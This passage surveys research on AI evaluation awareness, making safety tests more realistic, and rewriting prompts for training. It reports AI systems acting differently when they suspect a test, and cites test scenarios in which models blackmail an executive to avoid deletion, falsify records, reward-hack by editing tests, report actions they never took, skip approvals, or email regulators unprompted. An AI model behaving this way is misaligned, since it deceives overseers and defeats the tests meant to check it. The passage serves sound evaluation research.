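In May 2026, Anthropic published such an experiment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests:

1. Researchers derived three directions for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, much as Jeong and colleagues derived their user role vector. One of them came from comparing a prompt that said the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation with a prompt that said it was having a conversation with a user.
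2. They suppressed each direction while Claude went through 200 test scenarios run by an auditor model, which plays the user and the surroundings over many turns.
3. As a control, they did the same with directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Suppressing any of the three awareness directions made Claude less likely to mention being tested and moderately more likely to misbehave, especially by deceiving or cooperating with misuse. But it also made Claude's answers worse in general, and suppressing the control directions had similar, mostly smaller effects. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore have come from disrupting the model.

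Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports a version of the experiment on Mythos 5 at a tenth of the strength. The loss of quality was negligible, but the results were less consistent. Only one of the three directions clearly reduced talk of being tested and increased misbehaviour. Another increased misbehaviour without significantly reducing such talk, and the third had no clear effect on either. The control directions also changed the rate of misbehaviour, by an amount similar to or smaller than the change from the direction with the clearest effect.

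That direction came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching. It may capture ideas about hidden motives or rule-breaking as well as awareness of tests, so suppressing it could increase misbehaviour for other reasons. The 200 scenarios in both experiments also included unusually many in which Claude tended to mention being tested, so the average effect across all of Anthropic's tests may be smaller. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model can largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

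Other researchers have changed a model's written reasoning instead. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that removing thoughts about being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and inserting them reduced it, which agrees with the Claude results. But *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed the internal state of several open models and found that the effect on safety varied by model.

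#### Evidence that tests can make models look worse

For *models may behave worse when eval aware*, Google DeepMind researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in three existing sets of scenarios, without rewriting prompts or changing the model's internal state. The scenarios included falsifying patient records to pass an audit, cheating at a number-guessing game, and blackmailing an executive who was about to delete the model. A judge model read Gemini's reasoning for signs that it saw the situation as artificial.

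When Gemini's reasoning clearly treated the scenario as artificial, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. Among these cases, it behaved better than usual when it thought the scenario was a safety test or a trap, and worse when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a harmless simulation. In one run, it manipulated data while calling the scenario "an incredibly clever puzzle".

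Google DeepMind stresses that this is not causal evidence. Scenarios that look like puzzles may also make unethical shortcuts more obvious or tempting, so Gemini might have behaved just as badly without suspecting anything. But the pattern suggests another possible explanation for the results of Xiong and colleagues. Their original prompts openly invite the model to play a character, so a model might reasonably treat them as fiction and write a convincing lie.

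*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* suggests that models may also misbehave in tests because they are trying to please the researchers by doing what the test seems to call for. Its probing and steering experiments could not distinguish this from deliberate scheming.

#### When researchers rewrite the messages

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had an auditor model revise its messages and simulated tool results to look more like real use before sending them to the target model. A judge then scored each conversation for concerning behaviour. The scores rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5.

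As in the manager example, the rewriting changed more than the style. The tests became less blunt, more gradual and longer for all four models, which created different opportunities to misbehave:

- Sonnet 4.6 had often refused when the original tests announced a harmful goal. It was more likely to go along when the harm was part of routine work.
- Opus 4.8 more often reported actions that it had not taken and skipped required approvals. The longer tests gave it more room to do so, and some of those approval steps appeared only in the more realistic versions.
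- GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this after finding evidence of wrongdoing, receiving a blunt order to drop the matter, and having no person to turn to. The realistic versions no longer contained this combination.

The Claude models may therefore have scored higher because they are worse at resisting subtle requests than obvious ones, so their scores don't prove that they had been behaving well because they recognised a test. Similarly, GPT-5.5's lower score doesn't mean that it would behave better in a real situation with the same evidence of wrongdoing and the same blunt order. Its score still dropped in tests that stayed close to their original instructions, but those instructions leave the auditor a lot of freedom over the details.

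Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues in which sabotage fell to nearly zero when the environments were made more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. Since both things changed, the study doesn't show how much of the drop came from realism. The drop contrasts with the rise in concerning behaviour for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so behaviour doesn't change in a consistent direction even among models from the same company.

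#### Two kinds of suspicion

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all suspicion as the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) separates recognising that the surroundings are fake (simulation awareness) from recognising that the purpose is to test alignment. A model may attack a website it thinks is simulated because nobody would be harmed, which makes it look more dangerous than it is, while a model that recognises an alignment test may hold back and look safer than it is.

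Suspicion can both cause and prevent misbehaviour in the same test. Most of the models in that investigation considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, a model misbehaves in 10 only because its surroundings seem fake, and behaves well in another 10 only because it suspects an alignment test. The measured rate of misbehaviour would be the same as in real use, although suspicion had changed the outcome of 20 runs. A rewrite that made the website more convincing but left the purpose of the test obvious would then lower the rate, and one that hid the purpose but left the website unconvincing would raise it.

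## Why do rewritten tests still look like tests?

A rewriter can change the wording of a safety test, but it has to keep the situation, which often looks suspicious. Researchers regularly construct scenarios that real users rarely create, in which an agent's instructions conflict with its employer's wishes and the agent has an easy chance to act on the conflict. Better wording also leaves other signs in place, such as simulated files that are too tidy and conversations that build neatly towards a decision.

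### Asking a judge what gave the test away

One way to make a test more realistic is to ask a model what looks wrong with it and then fix those things. Researchers tried this on a benchmark for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that a model's developers or users don't share. In each scenario, an AI agent works for an organisation whose aims conflict with the agent's own instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as both judge and editor:

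1. The judge read a scenario and gave the probability that it was a test, along with its reasoning.
2. The editor received the scenario and this reasoning, and rewrote the scenario to remove the suspicious features. Its instructions were to keep the conflict between the goals and the details of how people oversaw the agent.
3. The judge rated the new version, which could then go through the loop again.

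The judge gave the original scenarios a 0.90 to 0.98 probability of being tests. Simple rewriting did not lower this probability, even after three to five rounds, when the scenarios barely worked as tests any more. The researchers then gave the editor specific strategies for adding realism. Two rounds with all the strategies combined lowered the probability to between 0.80 and 0.90. Further rounds lowered it to about 0.75 to 0.80, but by then the scenarios had changed too much to be usable. Real prompts for agents mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.35.

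The judge often objected to the basic design of the scenarios, in which a fairly short prompt contains an obvious conflict between goals and some outside pressure. The tests need this conflict, so the editor had to preserve it even though it made them recognizable. One of the researchers later added that when the editor no longer had to do so, the judge stopped taking the scenarios for tests. The researcher's remark came without published figures, but it fits the judge's reasoning.

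The probabilities that models give for a prompt being a test are hard to interpret. A researcher with experience of similar experiments said that recent Claude models tend to answer 0.7 to 0.9 for anything unrealistic and 0.1 to 0.3 once a scenario is realistic enough, with little in between. If so, a fall from 0.95 to 0.83 could be substantial progress towards the point where the rating suddenly drops. The researcher had seen this in only a couple of test environments, but *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports similar clustering when Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated realism from 0 to 10. Sonnet 4.5 also confidently labelled some real conversations as tests.

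The low scores for real prompts don't prove that the judge can recognise real use. Everyday requests to agents seldom contain a moral dilemma, so a judge that treated every dilemma as a test would produce the same scores. Real prompts with a serious conflict of goals would be a better comparison, but they are rare.

### Cues from the task and cues from its surroundings

Much of the later work on realism uses Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Each audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a guide from the nonprofit that now develops the tool, gives the example of a user near the start of a manic episode. The aim is to see whether the target model encourages the user's rash plans:

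1. The auditor model writes a system prompt for the target, invents any tools that the scenario needs, and sends a first message. In the example, the user wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada.
2. The target replies. If it uses one of the invented tools, no real program runs, and the auditor makes up the result.
3. The auditor reads the reply and writes the next message. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach, in which case the target has no memory of the discarded branch.
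4. At the end, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and signs that the target suspected a test.

In a standard audit, another model writes almost everything the target sees, so there are many places where something can look wrong. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) divides the signs of a test into two groups. Task cues come from the situation, for example when a model has unusual authority or contradictory goals. Surrounding cues come from how the auditor simulates it, for example when a user behaves implausibly or a tool gives results that contradict earlier ones.

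Researchers collected records of how staff at the UK AI Security Institute used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model summarised the tasks, and an auditor simulated the same kinds of tasks in a setup that copied Claude Code's system prompt and tools. Most models did worse than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

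The same setup was much less convincing when the task gave the target model a chance to sabotage safety research. Models could then pick out the simulated sessions, and they often mentioned the high stakes in their reasoning. The simulated environments were similar in both cases, so the task probably explains most of the difference.

Souly and colleagues argue that cues in the task itself don't necessarily spoil a test. If a model would also suspect a test when it met the same high-stakes task in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to how it would behave there. However, the suspicion must be about equally strong in both settings, and surrounding cues may add to it in the test. Whether it is equally strong is also hard to check, because models probably don't do many such tasks in real use yet.

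### Filtering the auditor's messages

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced two measures against surrounding cues. The first was a realism filter, a separate model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees the result and requests a rewrite if something is implausible. For the second, Anthropic's researchers revised the seed instructions by hand. They added names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent. They also removed language implying that nobody was watching, made opportunities for bad behaviour subtler, and placed them later.

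They tested the changes on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the filter and the new instructions together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3% in relative terms, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 10.5%. The filter alone reduced it by 37.2% and the new instructions alone by 21.7%. If the two measures worked independently, the combined drop would be roughly 51% (1 − 0.628 × 0.783). The actual drop is close to that, which suggests that the two measures mostly removed different cues.

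These figures count only suspicion that the target expressed. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

The filter also has to leave task cues alone, and it isn't always clear which sentences are task cues and which are just artificial style. A sentence telling the agent that nobody reviews its work may sound artificial, but deleting it changes the situation as well as the style, because an agent that expects a review has a practical reason to behave.

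Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most target models, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because some models missed or ignored the opportunities to act, which now came later and among mundane material.

Suppose a model notices an opportunity in all 100 of its audits and misuses it in 20. After the rewrite, it notices only 50 opportunities and misuses 10. The measured misuse rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the model still misuses one in five of the opportunities it notices.

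### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

A model might also recognise a test because the user's messages read like a model's writing. Researchers tried to fix this by building a generator that writes more like a person:

1. They took the first message from many WildChat conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of each.
2. They trained base models, which have not had assistant training, to produce the message from the description. In another version, they skipped the training and put many pairs of descriptions and messages in a base model's prompt.
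3. Claude Opus 4.5 then saw a real message next to a generated one with the same description, and had to pick the real one.

The base models fooled Opus 4.5 far more often than Haiku 4.5 did, even when Haiku's prompt also included many examples. Assistant bias is a natural explanation, since a base model given dozens of hurried messages continues in the same style. One real WildChat message begins "Make questions in tagalog about padrino system", without the "the" that a chat model would probably add before "padrino".

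But the models differed in more than assistant training. The base models were versions of Llama and DeepSeek, one with 405 billion parameters, while Haiku is a small model from another company. The generators' skill was also fairly narrow, and all of them were less convincing when writing requests for a coding agent.

The researchers then let a Petri auditor use one of the generators in 50 audits for sycophancy, and measured the realism win rate. To compute it, a judge model reads an audit $a$ next to each of $N$ real conversations $d_1, \dots, d_N$ and decides which of the two is more realistic:

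$$W(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge ranks } a \text{ above } d_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the audit wins and 0 if it loses, and researchers average $W$ over all their audits. An average of 0% means the judge always identifies the audit, and 50% means it does no better than guessing.

The generator raised the win rate from 23% to 47% when the judge saw only the first message of each conversation, but did not improve it when the judge saw the whole audit.

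The judge's reasoning helps explain why. When it correctly identified an audit, it commonly cited one of three signs:

- **Unrealistic user behaviour**, such as long and coherent messages from someone in a crisis. The generator reduced this from 21% of transcripts to 7%.
- **A neat story**, in which the user's situation escalates step by step. This remained common.
- **Harmful or sensitive subject matter**, which also remained common.

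The judge sometimes mistook a real conversation for the test. When it did, it often cited the harmful subject matter but rarely the neat story. A neat story is therefore better evidence of a simulation than a harmful subject, which makes the judge suspect real conversations too. A generator that writes one message at a time can't do much about the story, because the auditor controls where the conversation goes.

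### Real material for coding audits

In coding audits, the auditor has to imitate software as well as a user. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt. The user asks the target to fix a bug without changing the tests that check the code, but one of them is impossible to pass. A target that changes the test anyway is reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success instead of doing the task.

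The library raised the average win rate over real Claude Code sessions from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" much less often. It flagged slightly more inconsistencies between tool results, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated environment.

Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but with wide error bars. Perhaps suspicion has little effect on this behaviour, or perhaps the audits were still too easy to recognise, since the judge missed them only 32.8% of the time. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test. Their result adds to the mixed evidence on whether realism makes models behave better or worse.

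Real material helped much less in a higher-stakes scenario in which an agent learns that a newer model will replace it. With the library alone, the win rate stayed near 0%. A more detailed and plausible seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to that instruction raised it only to 19.3%. The main obstacle was the situation itself, which remained unusual even with authentic code.

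Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations. It consistently judged the ones with harmful requests less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. An audit about harm could therefore perfectly imitate a harmful conversation and still score below 50% against a mixed set. This bias was weaker with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, so the highest score an audit can reach depends on both the judge and the comparison set.

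### Spending more computation on each message

In the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues in which realistic audits changed the behaviour of different models in different directions, the target model itself helped to improve the audit. They call the method critique refinement:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a message or a tool result.
2. A separate copy of the target model reads the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use.
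3. The auditor revises the draft. The copy of the target compares the two versions, and the more realistic one stays.
4. In the main experiment, four drafts each go through two rounds of this, and the four winners then compete in a knockout tournament.

This uses far more computation than an ordinary audit but doesn't require a library of real material. The table shows realism win rates on about 149 seed instructions, with the target model as the judge.

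| Target model | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The targets also expressed less suspicion, although GPT-5.5 had expressed very little before. One researcher, who rated 65 transcripts without knowing which method had produced them, also found less suspicion after refinement. But every win rate was still well below 50%, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recognised the refined audits more than nine times out of ten.

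Revising a draft repeatedly in response to criticism worked much better than choosing from more drafts. On Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely helped. Ahlqvist and colleagues' explanation is that each critique identifies particular flaws for the auditor to remove, whereas its new drafts tend to repeat the same patterns.

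The refined audits also drifted away from what they were supposed to test, as the scenarios in the judge-and-editor loop had. A judge model scored how well each audit followed its seed instruction, from 0 to 1. Over the sixteen rounds with Sonnet 4.6, this score fell from 0.89 to 0.79. With GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.88 to 0.73 in the main version of the method.

GPT-5.5's audits drifted more from their instructions, which Ahlqvist and colleagues traced to the model's critiques. Only about 9% of these critiques stayed focused on the test's specific goal, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques for audits of GPT-5.5, the audits followed their instructions more closely again. Drift doesn't explain all of the gain in realism, though, because the win rate also rose on seed instructions that the refined audits followed about as well as the ordinary ones did.

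The extra computation could also be used for longer audits that try many approaches. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and start new branches. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch of each audit won 18% of comparisons on average, against 28% for critique refinement on the same comparison set. But the worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audits. Researchers who want to find as many problems as possible may therefore prefer more branches, at least while models rarely seem to adjust their behaviour to pass a test.

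### Petri 3.0 and real coding software

Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs when version 3.0 came out in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The new version separates the auditor from the target, so researchers can change one without changing the other. It also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which tests a single chosen behaviour in more depth.

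Meridian Labs' *Dish* describes the main change for realism, an add-on that runs the target inside a real coding agent such as Claude Code. The agent supplies its own system prompt and tools, while the auditor plays the user. Researchers can also load a real code repository, so the target reads real content when it opens a file.

The realism filter from Petri 2.0 is still available, but Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* lists it as off by default. If the model that runs the filter refuses to assess an action, the software approves the action so that the audit can continue. Refusals are probably most common in audits about dangerous subjects, so the filter may have the least effect on some of the tests that already look most suspicious.

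Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the add-on with 24 seed instructions for coding agents, 12 of which were rephrasings of the other 12. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% on GPT-5.5. The gains on the other three models were not statistically significant. Combining the add-on with critique refinement gave the highest win rate on every model, including 9% on GPT-5.5. The add-on alone did not reduce how often suspicion of a test appeared in the targets' outputs.

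These scenarios were mostly high-stakes, so task cues may have lowered the scores. To remove those cues, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor simulate the rest. A judge then compared each simulation with the real session that started with the same message. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, critique refinement and the add-on both scored below 20%.

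This is much worse than the near-chance results that Souly and colleagues found for ordinary tasks. Newer models may be better at spotting simulated surroundings. The comparison may also have been harder to pass, because differences in the surroundings are easier to see when two sessions start with the same message. When Ahlqvist and colleagues instead compared each simulation with all 50 real sessions, critique refinement scored 33.1% on Sonnet 4.6 and 27.1% on Opus 4.8.

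### How reliable is the realism win rate?

The win rate depends on the order of the transcripts as well as on the choice of real conversations. Menon compared ten Petri transcripts with ten real WildChat conversations and found that both judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, favoured whichever transcript came second. With Sonnet 4.5, the Petri transcripts' win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second than when they came first. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. In one pair, Sonnet 4.5 called a transcript a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first, and called the same transcript a genuine piece of research work when it came second.

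Showing each pair in both orders balances out the effect of order, but Menon found that win rates still differed from what individual scores implied. When the judges rated transcripts one at a time from 0 to 10, every audit had a lower average score than every real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. In direct comparisons balanced for order, the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Menon concludes that the win rate often makes audits look more realistic than individual scores do.

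Some of this gap may come from averaging. Suppose a judge reads an audit three times and scores it 2, 3 and 7, and gives a real conversation 5 each time. The audit's average is 4, so a comparison of averages counts it as a certain loss, although it scored higher in one of the three readings. Direct comparisons reveal this inconsistency. Averaging seems unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as Sonnet 4.5's, but the correct win rate may still be above 0%. The sample was small, and both judges came from Anthropic.

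In critique refinement, the target model helps to write the audit and then judges how realistic it is, so the method might just produce whatever that model rates as realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8 and vice versa. The figures changed, but critique refinement and the add-on still improved on ordinary audits, and the combination still did best.

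They also found that win rates don't always produce a consistent ranking. In simulations of ordinary coding tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target, audits with the add-on won 13.6% of comparisons with real sessions, and ordinary audits won 15.8%. But when the judge compared the two kinds of audit directly, it chose the one with the add-on 59.2% of the time.

Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that different transcripts may be realistic in different ways. Order effects could also be responsible. The researchers found the same contradiction within 13 of 250 individual comparisons, and in all 13 the ordinary audit ranked above the real session in one order and below it in the other.

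A higher win rate doesn't always mean a better imitation, either. In an earlier version of the experiment with the small model Haiku 4.5, ordinary audits already won 66% of the time, and critique refinement raised this to 83%. A judge that picks the audit 83% of the time tells the two kinds of transcript apart about as well as one that picks it 17% of the time, but it labels them the wrong way round. Haiku may be less likely to identify such an audit as a test, but it can still detect differences from real use, and those differences could affect its behaviour too.

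## What happens when rewritten prompts are used for training?

Developers rewrite training prompts to get more of them, to make them harder, or to prepare a model for users with different habits. Training on several styles at once may help a model handle unfamiliar wording, but replacing real prompts with rewrites in a single style can make the model worse. Few studies have measured either effect cleanly. Developers can easily overestimate the benefit if they also test on rewritten prompts.

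### What a model learns from a prompt

Developers usually train a chat model to write answers rather than prompts, but the prompts set the situations in which the model learns to give those answers.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

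where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the example answer after reading the prompt. It gets no credit for predicting $x$, but what it learns about $y$ depends on $x$.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed how strong this dependence can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with answers in capitalised Spanish, and the model then answered unrelated prompts the same way. They then repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem. When tested on prompts without that sentence, the new model answered in English, though still often in capitals. Their explanation is that the sentence makes Spanish answers unsurprising, so training does little to change the model's default language.

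A rewriter could accidentally teach a model to behave as intended only when the prompt asks for it. If a developer wants short answers and the rewriter adds "keep it brief" to every training prompt, the model may learn to be brief when asked but still give long answers otherwise.

Unwanted behaviour can also become tied to features of the training prompts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples could behave well on ordinary prompts but misbehave when a prompt resembled the harmful examples. A rewriter's stylistic habits might come to trigger misbehaviour in the same way if they appear in only part of the training data.

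In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward $r$ scores them. Training tries to increase

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x P(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

where $P(x)$ is again the share of prompts that are $x$, and the expectation is the average reward for the model's answers to it. Rewriting changes which prompts the model practises on, and it can also make the reward wrong. If a rewriter turns the question about average salaries into a request for a typical salary, but the answer key still contains the mean, the model gets penalised for correctly answering 35k. In a test, that mistake lowers a score. In training, it teaches the model to answer the wrong question.

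Many current training methods generate several answers to each prompt and reinforce the better ones. If the rewriter adds so much help that every answer is correct, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Evol-Instruct: making prompts harder

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, an early method for rewriting training prompts. Its developers thought that people write too many easy prompts and get tired of writing hard ones, so they had ChatGPT write the hard ones. Each round applied one of six operations, chosen at random. The table gives an invented example of each operation applied to "How do I keep tomatoes fresh?"

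| Operation | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Add a constraint | How do I keep tomatoes fresh for a week without a fridge? |
| Deepen the question | How do I keep tomatoes fresh, and why does a fridge spoil their flavour? |
| Make it more concrete | How do I keep cut cherry tomatoes fresh in a packed lunch? |
| Require more reasoning | I have 20 tomatoes that keep for five days, and I eat three a day. How many should I freeze? |
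| Complicate the input | Here are my kitchen's temperatures as a JSON table. Where should I keep tomatoes? |
| Write a new, rarer prompt | How do I stop quinces from browning in storage? |

The first five operations make a prompt harder ("in-depth"), and the last makes the collection broader ("in-breadth"). To keep the difficulty from rising too fast, the in-depth instructions allowed only 10 to 20 extra words per round.

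ChatGPT then answered each new prompt, and a filter rejected the rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judged that it added nothing to the original.
- The answer contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words.
- The answer consisted only of punctuation and common function words.
- The rewrite copied phrases from the rewriter's instructions, such as "given prompt".

Rejected prompts went back into the pool unchanged for another attempt in the next round. Four rounds turned 52,000 prompts into about 250,000. With no rejections the total would have been 260,000, so the filter seems to have removed only about one rewrite in 20. The rule about "sorry" removes questions that ChatGPT couldn't answer, along with requests that a model should refuse, so it limits how hard the prompts can get.

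Human raters preferred WizardLM to Vicuna, a model trained on 70,000 conversations from real ChatGPT users, when both had the same amount of training data. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher on its developers' test set and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's. The developers had deliberately included more hard questions in their test set, so we would expect a larger gap there if Evol-Instruct mainly helps with hard prompts. But the two models also learned from different answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the prompts contributed.

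### Starting from a document and a person

Most of Evol-Instruct's operations elaborate on an existing prompt, so the results depend heavily on the starting collection. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, tried to get more variety by starting from web pages, an approach called grounded synthesis:

1. They filtered 1.92 million conversations, including WildChat, down to 29,000 demanding first messages.
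2. For each message, they found a related web page and had a model imagine who might have sent the message and why.
3. Using these as examples, a model read a new web page, invented a user with a reason to ask for help, and wrote that user's prompt.
4. They scored the results and kept a million prompts on a wide range of topics.

To test whether the web pages and invented users helped, they trained Llama 3 8B on either 100,000 grounded prompts or 100,000 that a model had written from example prompts alone. The model trained on grounded prompts won 15.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's, against about 11% for the ungrounded version. It also solved 58% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 44% to 45%. The ungrounded prompts came from a 70-billion-parameter model and the grounded situations from a much smaller one, so the generator's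 ability can't explain these gains. But much of the maths gain came from pages about maths and code. Without them, the grounded version solved 50%.

Grounding gives the rewriter new material, but it doesn't make the prompts sound like something a person would type. In one published example, a web page on thyroid samples led to a medical researcher's question that was a single 51-word sentence.

### Terse, polished, or both?

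A company that launches a chatbot often has years of messages to human agents but none to the chatbot. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether rewriting the old messages could prepare a model for the new ones. They work at Amazon, and theirs is one of the few experiments that trains on rewritten prompts and tests on what people really typed:

1. They took the first message from each of 13,000 chats with human agents, labelled with what the customer wanted.
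2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each message from 1 to 5 on grammar, politeness and range of vocabulary. It then wrote a terse version, aiming one point lower on each measure, and a polished version, aiming one point higher.
3. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to identify what the customer wanted, using the originals, the terse versions, the polished versions, or all three.
4. They tested each model on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

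In the paper's example, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?" The figures in the table are relative to the original messages. The figures for real chatbot messages come from a separate comparison, converted to the same scale.

| Messages | Grammar | Politeness | Vocabulary | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages to chatbots | −5% | −13% | −1% | (test set) |
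| Terse only | −15.8% | −18.7% | −12.8% | −2.6% |
| Polished only | +56.9% | +67.5% | +47.7% | −1.8% |
| All three sets | +35.3% | +44.5% | +31.1% | +2.9% |

Zhang and Yu also tried rewriting the test messages instead of changing the model. If a message scored 2 or lower on any measure, Claude rewrote it in the style of messages to human agents. Accuracy fell by 1.9%.

They conclude that training on terse messages alone failed because a model needs a wider range of styles. That is plausible, since real users vary and a rewriter with a single target makes messages more alike. However, the terse versions also matched the test messages poorly. Their grammar scores fell about three times as far as they should have, and their vocabulary scores about nine times as far. On both measures, the untouched originals were closer to what people type to chatbots. Because the rewriter never matched the expected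 style, the experiment doesn't show that matching it fails.

Rewriting may also have removed clues about what the customer wanted. The rewritten Paris example no longer makes clear whether the customer wants help planning or is ready to book, but it keeps the same training label. When Claude's wording replaced the customer's, accuracy fell by a similar amount (1.8% to 2.6%) whether the new style was terse, polished or copied from the training data. Lost information would explain all three drops. Training a model on neutral paraphrases would have helped to test this.

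Combining all three sets may have helped because the combined set is more varied, because it is three times as large, or because, unlike the terse and polished sets, it includes the customers' own words. Training on 13,000 messages drawn from the combined set would have separated the effect of variety from that of size.

The make-up of the combined set is also unclear. An equal mixture of the three sets would average about 14% above the originals on grammar and 16% on politeness, but the reported figures are 35% and 45%. Polished messages would have to make up about two thirds of the set to produce those figures. Either the mixture was not equal or some of the averages are wrong.

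The differences in accuracy are also small. Zhang and Yu don't report the original accuracy, but if it was 80%, the model got about 31 more of the 1,357 messages right after training on the combined set and about 28 fewer after training on the terse set. They mark only the combined set's gain as statistically significant. The results support adding rewrites to real messages rather than replacing real messages with rewrites, but they come from one small model doing one task, and other researchers can't check them because the data are private.

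### When the match is real

Training on prompts similar to the test prompts can help a great deal when the prompts come from real users. In the WildChat study described earlier, Seegmiller and Preum trained three base models separately on each of 27 slices of the data, producing 81 models. When tested on a slice they weren't trained on, these models lost an average of 73% of comparisons with models trained on that slice. Losses were about twice as common when the training and test slices differed by user group or region as when they differed by time period.

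Differences in the quality of the example answers can't easily explain the losses across groups and regions. Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair in both directions. If one group had better answers to learn from, the model trained on them should often have won on the other group's prompts, but mismatched models almost never won. The larger of two Qwen models did no better than the smaller one.

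The loss rate across time periods may be lower partly because the two models shared much of their training data. The matched model was trained on everything up to the test month, and the mismatched model on everything up to an earlier month. The other splits may exaggerate the benefit of matching because heavy users often reused templates. The researchers removed exact repeats, but the matched model may still have been trained on near copies of its test prompts.

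These groups differ in their topics, languages and habits as well as in style. A rewriter that makes old prompts sound like a new group of users would reproduce only part of the difference.

### Varying the words around a question

NVIDIA uses a more cautious kind of rewriting for its Nemotron models. Nathawani reports in *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* that accuracy on internal science benchmarks varied by up to 15 points with the wording of the instructions. In one example, accuracy was 82% with "Select the best answer" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?"

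NVIDIA's pipeline keeps each question unchanged and varies the general instruction before it, the required answer format, and the order of the parts. A model writes about 1,000 versions with different tones, lengths and levels of strictness. The same model checks them, and 15% to 20% fail at least one basic check, for example because the instruction no longer asks for the right format. In the final training data, 25% of the multiple-choice questions keep a standard instruction and the other 75% get a varied one.

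The rewriter never changes the question, so it can't lose a fact or alter the correct answer. But it can change the requested answer format to one that the grader or the stored answers don't match. In reinforcement learning, each format comes with a search pattern that finds the model's final choice, so the reward works whichever format the prompt requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the stored answers have to follow the new format too. If a prompt asks for the letter in double brackets and the example answer puts it in a box, the model learns to ignore the instruction.

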